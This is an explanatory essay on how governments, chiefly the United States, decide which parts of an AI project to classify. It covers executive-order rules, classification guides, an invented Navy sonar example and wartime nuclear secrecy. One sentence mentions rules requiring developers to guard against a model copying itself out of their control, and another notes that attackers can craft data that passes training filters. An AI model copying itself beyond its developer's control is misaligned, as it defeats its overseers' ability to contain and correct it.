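# Classifying part of an AI project as a state secret: how governments decide what to restrict

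## State secrets and the parts of an AI project

A state secret is information that a government withholds from the public, under penalty of law, because disclosing it would harm the country's defence or foreign relations. In the United States the formal term is classified information, which an official has marked secret because disclosing it would damage national security. Most of what goes into an AI system comes from private companies and open research, so a government that wants to protect an advantage in AI usually restricts one part of a project and leaves the rest as ordinary commercial technology. Which part it restricts depends on how easily a rival could copy that part and whether the law lets the government restrict it.

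### The parts of an AI project

An advanced AI project, such as the building of a large language model, has eight parts that a government might want to protect.

- Chips are the processors on which a model trains and runs. They are the hardest part to copy, because only a handful of factories can make the most advanced ones, though a rival may still buy or smuggle finished chips.
- Data is the text, images, code and human feedback from which a model learns. Anyone who holds the files can duplicate them, but an outsider cannot rebuild a private collection, such as an agency's intelligence reports, from the public web.
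- Architecture is the design of a model: its components and how they connect. A few pages can hold it, and so can a good memory, so a rival who learns the design can rebuild it without taking a single file.
- The training method is the procedure by which the model learns, including the order of the data, the settings and the rewards for good answers. The main idea travels as easily as an architecture, while the many small settings tend to travel with the engineers who worked them out.
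- Code is the software that carries out the architecture and the training method. It copies like any other file, although a thief may need similar machines to make use of it.
- Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which together with its architecture are enough to run it. A copy is exact and spares the thief the whole cost of training, but the files are very large, and a security team can watch for a transfer of that size.
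- Test results are measurements of what the system can do and where it fails. One sentence can give a result away, while producing it afresh takes access to both the system and the test.
- Uses are the tasks to which an operator puts the system, such as picking out targets in satellite photographs. A copy of the model does not reveal them; they leak through people, documents and logs.

Researchers often group architectures and training methods together as algorithmic insights, or as algorithmic secrets when a developer keeps them to itself. One such insight can advance the whole field, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says an algorithmic secret could let its holder train a powerful model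 with fewer resources, and judges that security for these secrets is probably more neglected than security for weights. *AI Integrity* (2026) likewise finds this area of security "significantly underdeveloped", but focuses more narrowly on the filters that remove malicious material from training data. An attacker who knows how a filter works can write material that passes it.

Companies guard most of these parts themselves. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that trade secrecy has become the default protection for algorithms and source code. It covers information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable care to protect. The US Economic Espionage Act adds criminal penalties for theft. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks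 to protect them from theft, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that these precautions must also cover a model copying itself out of its developer's control. A company under either set of rules may still publish its architecture or release its weights, unless the government has classified them.

### What the United States may classify

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed, sets the rules for nearly all classified information in the United States. Under it, information may become classified only if four conditions hold together:

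1. The person making the decision is an original classification authority, an official empowered to decide for the first time that a piece of information is secret.
2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information belongs to one of eight listed categories.
4. The official determines that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can say what the damage would be.

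The classification level depends on the damage expected from disclosure. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Officials with significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and they must not classify information at all if they have significant doubt that it needs to be secret.

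These words leave a lot of room for interpretation. The White House text defines damage as harm to the national defense or foreign relations, taking into account factors such as the information's sensitivity, value and usefulness, but it doesn't explain how to tell serious harm from exceptionally grave harm. Lauren Harper, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026), calls the central phrase vague and wants Congress to require a strict definition. Courts seldom make the terms more precise, and no one can enforce the rule about doubt in court. When someone sues for a withheld record, judges generally accept an agency's account of the harm if it is plausible and reasonably specific, according to *Exemption 1*, a guide by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press to the secrecy exemption in the Freedom of Information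 Act. But in 2019 a federal court in Washington rejected some of the FBI's redactions because the bureau had not explained how disclosure would cause any harm.

The power to classify belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and to officials who receive it from them in writing. Hundreds of officials hold it in the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, according to an Air Force notice described in ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026). These officials make the original decisions about what is secret. Everyone else who handles secrets makes derivative decisions, which apply the original ones to new documents, often with the help of a classification guide that lists the elements of a project and the secrecy level of each. In 2017, the last year for which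 government-wide figures exist, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, by Harper's account. That is more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one, so a single judgement that an architecture is secret can lead people who had no part in it to classify a great many documents. The figures are rough because the agencies' data was so poor, which is why the oversight office stopped publishing them.

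Of the eight categories, the one that fits AI most directly covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. An architecture or a training method would most naturally fall there. Other parts of a project fit other categories:

- A test that shows how a model breaks into a particular network concerns the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
- A spy agency's use of a model concerns intelligence activities and methods, a category that also takes in cryptology, the making and breaking of codes.
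- A model that guides a missile concerns weapons systems and military operations.
- A model's help with designing a pathogen may concern the development of weapons of mass destruction.

The three remaining categories are foreign relations, information from foreign governments, and programs for safeguarding nuclear materials. Information in any category must also meet the other conditions for classification.

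The White House's order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition, so protecting an AI company from its commercial rivals is not a lawful reason for secrecy.

Under these rules, each classified document must show which of its portions are secret and which are not. When only a small portion of a document is secret, officials should put it in a separate addendum whenever practicable. Under the rule on compilation, officials may also classify a collection of harmless items if together they reveal a connection that meets the standard for classification and that no single item reveals. In a military example from the Reporters Committee, ratings of the resources of each major US Army combat unit were unclassified individually,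 but a court accepted that the full set was secret because it would reveal the fighting potential of the whole Army. A list of the data sources, chips and settings behind a government AI model could raise the same issue.

Every decision must carry a date or event at which the secrecy ends, ordinarily no more than 25 years away.

The order remains in force as of early December 2026. In August, the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, described it as the source of the current rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). None of the notices to agencies that ISOO lists through November 4, 2026, announces a replacement. ISOO (2026) applied the order to AI systems in a March 30 notice, which bars agency staff from entering classified information into a system that connects to the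 internet or to any other environment not approved for such material. Outside the nuclear field, these rules are based almost entirely on an executive order rather than statute, so a president can rewrite them without Congress.

### The ownership limit

The order does not make information secret simply because the information is powerful. If a private laboratory designs an architecture with its own money and staff, the government does not own the design, and the design was not produced by or for the government. The order can then apply to the design only if the government controls it.

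The order does not define control, but ISOO's regulations define it as the authority of the agency that originates information, or its successor, to regulate access to that information. The Reporters Committee describes a 2011 case in which a court applied the same definition, taken from an earlier order, to information from detainees whom the government had interrogated. The court held that the government controlled the information because it alone could regulate access to the documents, whether or not it later released the detainees. Even this broad reading of control fits a private architecture badly, because no agency originated the design and no agency has exclusive authority over something the company could post online.

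The Department of Defense makes the same distinction more sharply in its manual *DoD Information Security Program* (2012, last amended in January 2025). When contractors or individuals do research independently, without access to classified information on the specific subject, officials may not classify the results unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them or the researcher asks for classification. A researcher who asks can keep ownership. Researchers who believe their work may need protection should safeguard it and submit it for a decision. But if they then refuse a security clearance and the government acquires no interest in the work, it stays unclassified. For unclassified results, the manual recommends considering other controls, such as export controls.

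So an architecture's legal status can depend on how it was developed. The government cannot classify an architecture that a laboratory invents alone, but if engineers develop the same one under a defence contract, they produce it for the government, and an official may classify it if the other conditions hold. The manual's protection also does not apply when the inventors had access to classified work on the same specific subject, which matters more as AI companies take on more government work. ExecutiveGov reported that in May 2026 the department signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks. An agency may classify what it does with a commercial model on such a network, but this gives it no claim to the model's design.

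Test results can likewise be secret when the model is not. A government agency that measures what a private model can do may classify the measurement because the agency produced it. An executive order of June 2, 2026 relies on this authority. It directs agencies to build a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models, including private companies' models (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*).

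Congress could change the ownership limit by statute, as it has for nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that classifying private AI research would require new legislation, which would then face a constitutional challenge as a prior restraint. A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before publication, and US courts presume such bans unconstitutional. Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights. If they are right, the Constitution most strongly protects algorithms from compulsory secrecy, and these are also the part of a project that a departing employee can most easily carry out in memory. The question remains open because the leading case on software as speech ended without a Supreme Court ruling.

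### Other instruments that reach private work

Governments that cannot classify a private project have other ways to restrict it. In the United States there are five main ones.

- Restricted Data is the legal category for nuclear weapons information, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it.
- A secrecy order, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, forbids an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application.
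- An export control requires a licence to send a technology abroad or to share it with foreign nationals; the Commerce Department used this power on June 12, 2026, the law firm Paul, Weiss reports, to make the AI company Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models.
- Contract terms bind a company that accepts government money, data or access to keep agreed parts of the work confidential.
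- Under a voluntary agreement a company accepts limits or government testing without any legal duty to do so, which is the approach of the June 2 order; its text, Lennett notes, rules out any mandatory licensing of AI models.

Each instrument applies under different conditions, and a company can avoid some of them. A laboratory that protects its architecture as a trade secret files no patent application, so the government has no application to put under a secrecy order. Restricted Data is defined by subject, and an AI architecture is not nuclear weapons information, though a model's output might be. A company can also decline a contract or a voluntary agreement. Export controls require neither the company's consent nor government ownership, but they govern transfers to foreigners and do not classify the technology itself. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the Invention Secrecy Act,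 the nuclear rules and export controls among possible precedents for protecting algorithmic secrets, but leaves their relevance to AI for further research.

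## How a classification guide divides a project

When the government owns or controls a project, an official still has to decide which parts are secret. In the US military, the official records those decisions in a classification guide. The Department of Defense's *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025) is the current manual for writing one. It replaced the department's *Instructions for Developing Security Classification Guides* (2013), which is still useful for its sample entries.

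A guide usually covers one system, plan, program or mission. An original classification authority must approve it in writing and review it at least every five years. The department does not release guides, even unclassified ones, to the public, because a list of what matters most in a project could help an adversary. Outsiders therefore know much more about how guides are written than about what they contain.

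### Finding the elements that matter

The department's procedure has 13 steps. Officials first confirm that the information is eligible for classification under Executive Order 13526. They also search an index of existing guides, because they may not make a new decision about information that another authority has already classified.

They then break the project into elements, which are items of information specific enough to have their own lines in the guide. In the method described in the Department of Defense's 2013 edition, officials sort everything about the project into a few large categories, discard any that plainly contain nothing secret, and keep splitting the rest until they reach specific items. Both editions include checklists. Many of the items, such as thrust and burn rate, come from aircraft and missiles, but accuracy, failure rates, input data, power requirements and test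 results also apply to AI.

An overly broad element, such as "the model's design", makes the guide's users guess what it covers. The Department of Defense expects such guesses to lead to both too much secrecy and too little. For the same reason, it no longer allows a guide to give a range of levels, such as "Unclassified to Secret". The 2013 edition allowed ranges if a remark explained when each level applied.

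Officials also have to find out what other people already know. They look for four things:

- what anyone has published on the subject, in the United States or abroad
- what Americans have achieved but not published
- what other countries, friendly or not, have achieved but not published
- how much foreigners know about the unpublished American work

Officials usually need intelligence reports to answer the last two questions. In AI, even the second is hard to answer, because companies keep many of their methods as trade secrets and an official may not know that a private laboratory is already ahead of the government. If a classified fact leaks and a newspaper prints it, it stays classified until an official declassifies it.

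Next, officials work out what advantage the project gives the United States and which elements produce it. The manual has dozens of questions for this purpose, including the following:

- What does the project do better, faster or cheaper than anything like it?
- Which information do only Americans have?
- How much sooner could someone who knew the details have reached the same point, and which details would save the most time?
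- Would the advantage shrink if other countries knew how far the work had advanced?
- Would knowledge of the weak points help an enemy to plan countermeasures?
- "What are the things that really make this effort work?"

Asking how much time a disclosure would save a rival is especially useful for algorithmic insights. A training method that took two years to find may take an hour to explain, so it saves a rival far more time than most other details would. But officials must also ask how long they can protect that lead, which may not be long because people who know the method can remember it and pass it on.

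### Damage, cost and duration

Besides identifying an advantage, the official must be ready to describe the expected damage for each element in writing if someone challenges the decision. The executive order leaves the degrees of damage vague, but the Department of Defense gives its officials some guidance. Damage is at the Confidential level if it stops one or more primary functions, at the Secret level if it stops a significant proportion of them, and at the Top Secret level if the loss is catastrophic. In science and technology, the compromise of "significant" developments points to Secret, while the release of state-of-the-art developments "vital" to national security points to Top Secret. A new AI architecture could fit either description, so its level may depend on how important one official thinks it is.

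None of the 13 steps requires officials to weigh the cost of secrecy against its benefit. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) reports that the United States spent over $16 billion on protecting classified information in 2015, a figure that leaves out the value of research that people could not share. The manual deals with cost only indirectly. Under the manual, officials should follow the rule about doubt and spend security resources only on information that warrants protection. They also consider whether classification would protect the information effectively and whether another measure would work just as well.

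The Department of Defense's 2013 edition was firmer on that last point. It barred officials from classifying information if there was no reasonable possibility of protecting it. It also told them to look for a "net national advantage" but to count only the benefits, without subtracting any drawbacks. The 2025 edition drops the word "net". An official who thinks secrecy would slow down a whole field of research can consider that, but the procedure has no place to record it.

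The official then assigns each element a level, a reason (one of the executive order's eight categories) and a duration. The duration is usually limited to 25 years, with exceptions for human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. It depends on how long the information will stay sensitive, not on its level, so a Top Secret element can expire before a Confidential one. In one of the 2013 samples, a shipping date is Confidential from the decision to ship until the goods are unloaded. In another, an aircraft's maximum speed is Secret during development and drops to Confidential once the aircraft is ready for operations.

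### The form of an entry

An entry in a guide has seven columns, and three short statements under each classified entry explain the decision. The table below shows all ten parts. The example on the right comes from an imaginary Navy project called Lantern, which uses AI to recognize submarines by their sound.

| Part of the entry | What the official writes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Element of information | One specific item | Design of the component that combines sounds from several drifting buoys |
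| Classification | One level, never a range | Secret |
| Reason | A category from the executive order | Scientific and technological matters relating to national security |
| Declassification date | A date or event within 25 years | December 5, 2036 |
| Dissemination controls | Any further limits on who may receive it | Not releasable to foreign nationals |
| Controlled unclassified information | A category, if the element is unclassified but still restricted | Blank, because the element is classified |
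| Remarks | Anything else the user needs | The published base model has its own entry |
| Value | Why the element is worth protecting | It lets cheap buoys locate a submarine together that none could locate alone |
| Damage | What disclosure would do | A rival could copy the component or learn how to defeat it |
| Unclassified | What people may say openly | The Navy is studying AI for sonar |

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, was already using the three statements. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) called them a best practice, and the department now requires them in every guide. They help users write an unclassified version of a document when possible.

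One Department of Defense sample that is close to AI covers intelligence sources or methods that exceed what universities and private companies use. Such methods are classified to protect a technical advantage, and disclosure would do damage by letting adversaries adopt similar technology or find ways around it. The agency may still say openly that it wants to use new technologies. A method that is ahead of the private sector one year may no longer qualify the next, so a guide for AI could go out of date long before its five-year review.

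### Two parallel methods from engineering

Engineers in weapons programs separately look for critical program information, the elements that give US forces their technical advantage. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) includes software algorithms among the possible elements. The main purpose is to keep an enemy who captures or buys the equipment from reverse engineering it. Some programs have no such elements, according to *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*, a guide from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's buyers and program managers.

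The search starts with the technologies in which the United States has a significant lead. For each one, engineers look up a threshold, the level of performance above which a capability counts as advanced. They then break the system down as far as its stage of development allows and pick out the pieces that exceed a threshold. A technique is a strong candidate if it meets three conditions:

1. Only the US government or US industry has it.
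2. No alternative technique would achieve the same result.
3. The system's performance depends on it.

The second condition could exclude many AI techniques, because a rival may be able to match a clever architecture with a different design and more chips.

Engineers drop commercial products that the program has not modified. They also drop target locations and the system's own weaknesses, both of which a classification guide may make secret. For the elements that remain, they estimate the risk from three factors:

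- consequence, which includes the time and money the United States would need to regain its lead
- exposure, the likelihood that an adversary will get hold of the equipment
- threat, meaning foreign interest in the element and the skill to obtain it

The department must then assess each element for classification in the usual way. An element can therefore be critical program information without being classified. The program still protects such an element by other means, such as anti-tamper devices.

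MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centers for the US government, designed *Crown Jewels Analysis* to start from an organization's mission and find the computer assets on which that mission most depends. These "crown jewels" can be hardware, software or data (MITRE, 2021). Organizations already know many of their own, but the analysis can also reveal unexpected ones.

*Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) applies the method to equipment such as power networks. Analysts list the mission's objectives, the tasks that support each objective, the functions that support each task and the assets that support each function. They give every link a weight, then work back up from an asset to see what would happen if it failed. They rate the result as total mission failure, significant degradation, partial loss with a workaround,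 or little or no loss. In one example, a gateway connects control equipment to the rest of a power company's network. If it fails, operators cannot monitor electricity distribution properly, and the company may no longer be able to supply power safely.

The analysis identifies what a mission cannot do without, but that does not determine what should be secret. The assets that Kertzner and colleagues list include routers, firewalls and workstations, which anyone can buy. An official using the method for classification would have to remove these commercial items. Even then the list might be long, and researchers at RAND doubt that anyone can single out a few crown jewels in an AI project.

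### Secrets revealed by association

The Department of Defense does not allow officials to classify unmodified off-the-shelf hardware, even if it is a critical part of a secret system, but they may classify the fact that a particular project uses it. The 2013 edition of the department's guidance gives the example of a commercial radio receiver. The receiver's sensitivity and frequency coverage are unclassified because any customer can look them up, but its use in the project is Secret. In another example, a power requirement is unclassified on its own and becomes Secret when someone connects it with a particular model number.

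This is classification by association, and it matters because ordinary paperwork often connects a product or a skill with a project. A purchase order shows what an office bought, how much of it, when, and where the supplier delivered it. A job advertisement shows what kind of expert the office lacks. According to the Department of Defense, intelligence agencies normally classify their recruiting and hiring policies, as well as contracts that reveal their specific interests and expertise.

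Compilation extends the same idea to items that are harmless individually but could cause damage together. To classify a combination, the official must be able to say how disclosing it would cause damage. Having a large amount of information in one place is not a sufficient reason. The guide should identify such combinations in advance, since the people who apply it may each see only one of the items.

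The 2025 edition includes a question that the 2013 edition did not, about whether a capability is susceptible to "data aggregation from artificial intelligence". Software that can read every public contract, job advertisement and research paper may find connections that no human analyst would have time to look for. That makes it harder for officials to predict which combinations of information are dangerous. If they respond by classifying more of the paperwork, they add to the burden of secrecy, and buyers and recruiters with no interest in the technology will have to work under secrecy rules.

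### An invented project, part by part

Suppose that under Lantern, the Navy drops small, disposable buoys into a strait. Each buoy carries an underwater microphone and a commercial chip that runs an AI model to detect one class of submarine. A Navy contractor built the model by downloading a published sound-recognition model, adding a new component and fine-tuning the result (training it further) on the Navy's recordings. The project's name and its general subject, sonar, are public.

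The table shows how an official might divide the project in December 2026. Every entry is invented, including the levels and dates.

| Part of the project (invented) | Level | Reason | Secrecy ends | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chips: model and specifications | Unclassified | None | Not applicable | The Navy buys them unmodified, so the official may not classify them, although the buoys cannot work without them |
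| Downloaded base model: design and weights | Unclassified | None | Not applicable | Anyone can download the model, and the government does not own it |
| Base model: the fact that Lantern uses it | Confidential | Vulnerabilities of systems | When the Navy replaces the model, or December 2031 | A rival could study the same model to find sounds that confuse it, but would not have the Navy's changes |
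| New architecture component: its design | Secret | Scientific and technological matters | December 2036 | The contractor produced it for the Navy, nobody has published an equivalent, and the design would save a rival years of work |
| Sensor data: recordings of submarines | Secret | Intelligence sources and methods | December 2051 | They show which submarines the Navy has recorded and how close it came to them |
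| Fine-tuned weights | Secret | Capabilities of systems | December 2051 | A rival could run the model to test ways of hiding from it, and might recover traces of the recordings |
| Test scores: exact detection range and error rates | Secret | Capabilities of systems | When Lantern leaves service, or December 2041 | A captain who knew the range could stay outside it |
| Test scores: the statement that Lantern beats older software | Unclassified | None | Not applicable | It contains no figure that a captain could use |
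| Intended use: sonar research in general | Unclassified | None | Not applicable | The public already knows about it |
| Intended use: buoys in a particular strait | Secret | Military plans and operations | When the operation ends, or December 2036 | Submarines could take another route, or a rival could collect the buoys |

Where the table gives two end points, the earlier one applies. Nothing in the table is Top Secret, because this imaginary Navy has other ways of finding submarines and could carry on without Lantern. Three of the seven parts needed more than one entry because the official had to separate the base model from its use, the exact scores from a general claim of good performance, and the operation from the research.

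The engineering methods would divide the project differently. The new component and the fine-tuned weights would probably count as critical program information. Both are highly exposed because anyone with a boat can pick up a drifting buoy, so engineers might design the buoy to erase its memory when someone opens the case. The chips would be crown jewels, because no buoy works without one, but they could be neither critical program information nor classified. The exact test scores are Secret but would not be crown jewels, because the buoys would work just as well without them.

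The entry for the chips also has a flaw. Suppose the Navy publishes an order for 3,000 of them that names Lantern as the project and asks for delivery to a company that makes only drifting buoys. The order is unclassified according to the table, but a foreign analyst who reads it learns that the model will run on buoys, which is part of the classified use, and can estimate from the quantity how large an area they will cover. If the same company then advertises for technicians at a port beside the strait, the analyst can guess where the Navy will put the buoys. The order reveals the use of buoys by association, and the order and the advertisement together point to the location by compilation.

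To fix this, the official could give the chips two entries, as in the sample for the radio receiver. The chip itself would stay unclassified, and the fact that Lantern uses it would become Secret. The Navy could then include the chips in a larger order for many projects and have them delivered to a general warehouse. But staff who handle Lantern's purchases would need security clearances, and fewer suppliers could compete for the work.

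### How many guides there are, and how well they work

The Department of Defense had 2,139 classification guides at the start of its 2022 review and 1,810 at the end. Its offices canceled 283 and merged or replaced another 92. They changed the content much less. Across all the guides, reviewers lengthened the period of secrecy three times and shortened it once. Offices seem to have mostly cleared out old guides and seldom reconsidered how long their secrets needed to last.

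The large number of guides makes conflicts likely. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had 150 guides containing 3,500 decisions. While merging them into four, its staff had to remove duplicates and resolve contradictions. The US military command for Europe, however, discovered that some of its information systems had no guidance at all.

The Pentagon's AI office considered a single AI guide for the whole department and rejected the idea. It had already written a guide for its own work and studied the one for Project Maven, an earlier military AI program. It concluded that AI changes too quickly and the department's projects vary too much for one document to cover them all. It also noted that an AI system's output, or even its existence, may need a different level of secrecy from its data or algorithms. The office instead recommended common principles, with each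 program covering AI in its own guide, although the Pentagon now has a guide for language models. Two programs could therefore classify the same architecture differently, which the 2025 manual permits as long as both officials know about the difference and explain it in their guides.

Officials themselves say the system produces many errors. In a memo of October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications that trap data and slow innovation, ExecutiveGov reported. In an August notice, the Air Force described high error rates and frequent overclassification, which means keeping information more secret than it needs to be. Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, also calls overclassification rampant. None of these accounts includes a measured error rate, and the Air Force had a reason to stress the problem because it was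 seeking industry's help with a replacement system.

Souza and colleagues studied nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s. They trained machine-learning algorithms to predict whether a cable was classified, using its text, subject, sender and recipient. The algorithms identified 90 percent of the classified cables, with a false positive rate below 11 percent, so officials' decisions were fairly predictable. Cables about military matters and international negotiations were especially likely to be secret, and the words in the message were the most useful predictor.

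Predictable decisions can still be wrong, since an algorithm can also learn a habit of classifying too much. When the researchers examined the algorithms' apparent mistakes, they found that many were human errors. The database listed hundreds of cables as unclassified although their own text showed they were classified. Officials had received some cables as secret and sent them on as unclassified. Other cables had never been classified, although experts with security clearances judged that they would have been highly sensitive at the time. One such cable reported what a confidential informant had told US diplomats about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son. The researchers also found examples of overclassification.

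The algorithms did worst with "Limited Official Use", a label for sensitive cables that had no clear definition. That result supports the manual's emphasis on precise entries. But the study covers diplomatic messages from 50 years ago, and decisions about technical projects may be more consistent or less so. A direct test would be to give several officials the same documents and compare their answers. Souza and colleagues knew of no such experiment in 2016, even though the government had been classifying information for 75 years.

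Feinberg's memo orders a Pentagon trial of a set of AI tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The Air Force has until early April 2027 to provide a limited version. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for all original classification decisions, which could make conflicts between guides much easier to find. The department began to introduce it in November, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). However, Souza and colleagues point out that software that learns from past decisions can be only as accurate as those decisions are consistent. If two offices have classified the same kind of architecture differently, their records will not show which was right.

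## The atomic bomb and information that is secret from birth

In 1940, physicists in the United States divided their field into open and secret parts before the government was interested in doing so. The army tightened their system during the war. In 1946 Congress passed a law that automatically makes nearly everything about nuclear weapons secret. The government interprets the law as covering even information that a private citizen works out alone. The law is the broadest exception to the rule that the US government may classify only information that it owns, produced or controls.

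### The papers that physicists withheld

Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to persuade colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject. He nearly succeeded, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. Leading British physicists and several American groups agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because they doubted that everyone would keep the pact. In April 1939 they published an estimate of the number of neutrons released, which led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

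Szilard tried again in 1940, beginning with his own work. On February 14, Tate (1940), the editor of the *Physical Review*, acknowledged Szilard's manuscript on chain reactions in uranium and carbon, which Szilard had asked the journal not to print yet. In April an admiral attending a government committee on uranium told the physicists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because the government would do nothing. By June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. His committee cleared the harmless ones for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. It planned to have the sensitive papers published later with their original dates, so that the authors would not lose credit.

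Louis Turner of Princeton wrote one of the papers that the physicists held back. It predicted that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could sustain fission. This was plutonium, the material of the Nagasaki bomb. But the *Physical Review* of June 15 carried a report from Berkeley on the first step of this process. The Berkeley scientists had not noticed the connection with fission, and British scientists protested the report's publication.

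Another withheld result concerned carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many. The main candidates were heavy water, which was very scarce, and carbon in the form of graphite. In April 1940 Herbert Anderson and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University measured carbon's cross section, a measure of how likely an atom is to absorb a passing neutron. They got 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he agreed when George Pegram, the group's senior administrator, eventually made the same request.

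In January 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg made a similar measurement on the purest graphite that German industry produced in quantity. He got 9.2 millibarns for the graphite and about 7.5 for the carbon in it. A colleague had calculated that no chain reaction was possible above 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable. Germany then relied on heavy water and never obtained enough. In *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, part of a history of US classification, Quist suggests that the German program might have gone very differently if its scientists had seen the American result. Weart says that publication might have changed the course of the war.

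Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, dispute this story. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data and found errors on both sides. Fermi's figure is close to the modern value of about 3.2, but they think he reached it through an error, because the impurities in his graphite should have made the figure higher. Bothe's figure for German graphite was about a fifth too high. The German graphite was still poor, because it contained more boron, which strongly absorbs neutrons, than any graphite Fermi's team considered.

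Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron in April 1941. The German army knew about the boron when it rejected carbon in February 1942, but believed that industry could not make purer carbon. According to Park and colleagues, the Americans succeeded because they found an exceptionally pure petroleum coke, the raw material for graphite, in Pennsylvania. The government then took over a large manufacturer's production and had the furnaces run hotter to burn off more impurities.

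This evidence greatly weakens the case that the secret mattered, although it does not rule it out. If Fermi had published in 1940, Bothe would have had reason to suspect impurities some months before Hanle found them, and Germany might have begun looking for purer graphite sooner. But Germany's greater difficulty was obtaining the coke, and knowing Fermi's number would not have solved that.

Their silence also alerted the Soviet Union. In early 1942 a young physicist, Georgy Flyorov, looked through American and British journals and found nothing on fission. The field's best-known scientists had stopped publishing. He concluded the Americans had made the work secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay, as the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts. By October the Soviet Union had a scientist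 to lead a bomb project.

Secrecy slowed the Americans too. In 1940, scientific administrators introduced compartmentalization, under which people learn only what their task requires, largely to convince the military that academics could keep secrets. Szilard told the Senate in 1945 that this practice had kept American scientists from realizing that they could separate enough of the right kind of uranium for a bomb. British scientists, who were free to compare notes, worked it out in 1941. Szilard believed that without the delay the United States would probably have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. Nobody can test that claim, and Szilard was a determined critic of the system, but Quist, who has no such grievance, also judges that secretiveness among the project's early leaders probably caused a significant delay.

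### What the Smyth Report released

The army took over in 1942 and treated everything about the Manhattan Project as secret, including its existence. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that an atomic bomb worked, and the bombing of Nagasaki revealed that plutonium could fuel one. Quist, in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information*, counts these as the first two declassifications. The third was an official history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, which the government published within days of the Nagasaki bombing. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, describes it as a delicate balance between openness and secrecy.

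Officials expected that releasing selected facts would make the rest easier to protect, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. They also expected other people to start talking. In an account that JF Ptak Science Books (2008) reproduces, one official involved in the decision called a careful statement "the lesser evil" because it would draw attention from less careful ones.

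Smyth and Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's director, General Leslie Groves, drew up rules for what the report could contain. There were three groups of tests:

1. The information was important to a reasonable understanding of the project, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or they could deduce or guess it once they knew that the project had succeeded.
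3. It had no real bearing on making atomic bombs, or a small team could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. The team could have 15 people, no more than five of them senior.

Quist says an item had to pass at least one test in each group, but the wording he reproduces is looser because it joins the second and third groups with "or". On either reading, the rules required officials to estimate how much work a disclosure would save a rival. The Pentagon's current manual for classification guides contains much the same question, but the 1945 version is more exact because it specifies the team, the laboratory and the time.

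The *Smyth Report* (1945), formally titled *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, explained the general physics of the bomb and how the project was organized. It described the 1940 measurements on carbon and the decision to work with graphite and uranium, but left out how to construct a bomb. Groves wrote in the foreword that military security prevented anyone from telling the full story. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, the government withheld every technical specification of the production processes and also some basic physics, such as the properties of the heaviest elements.

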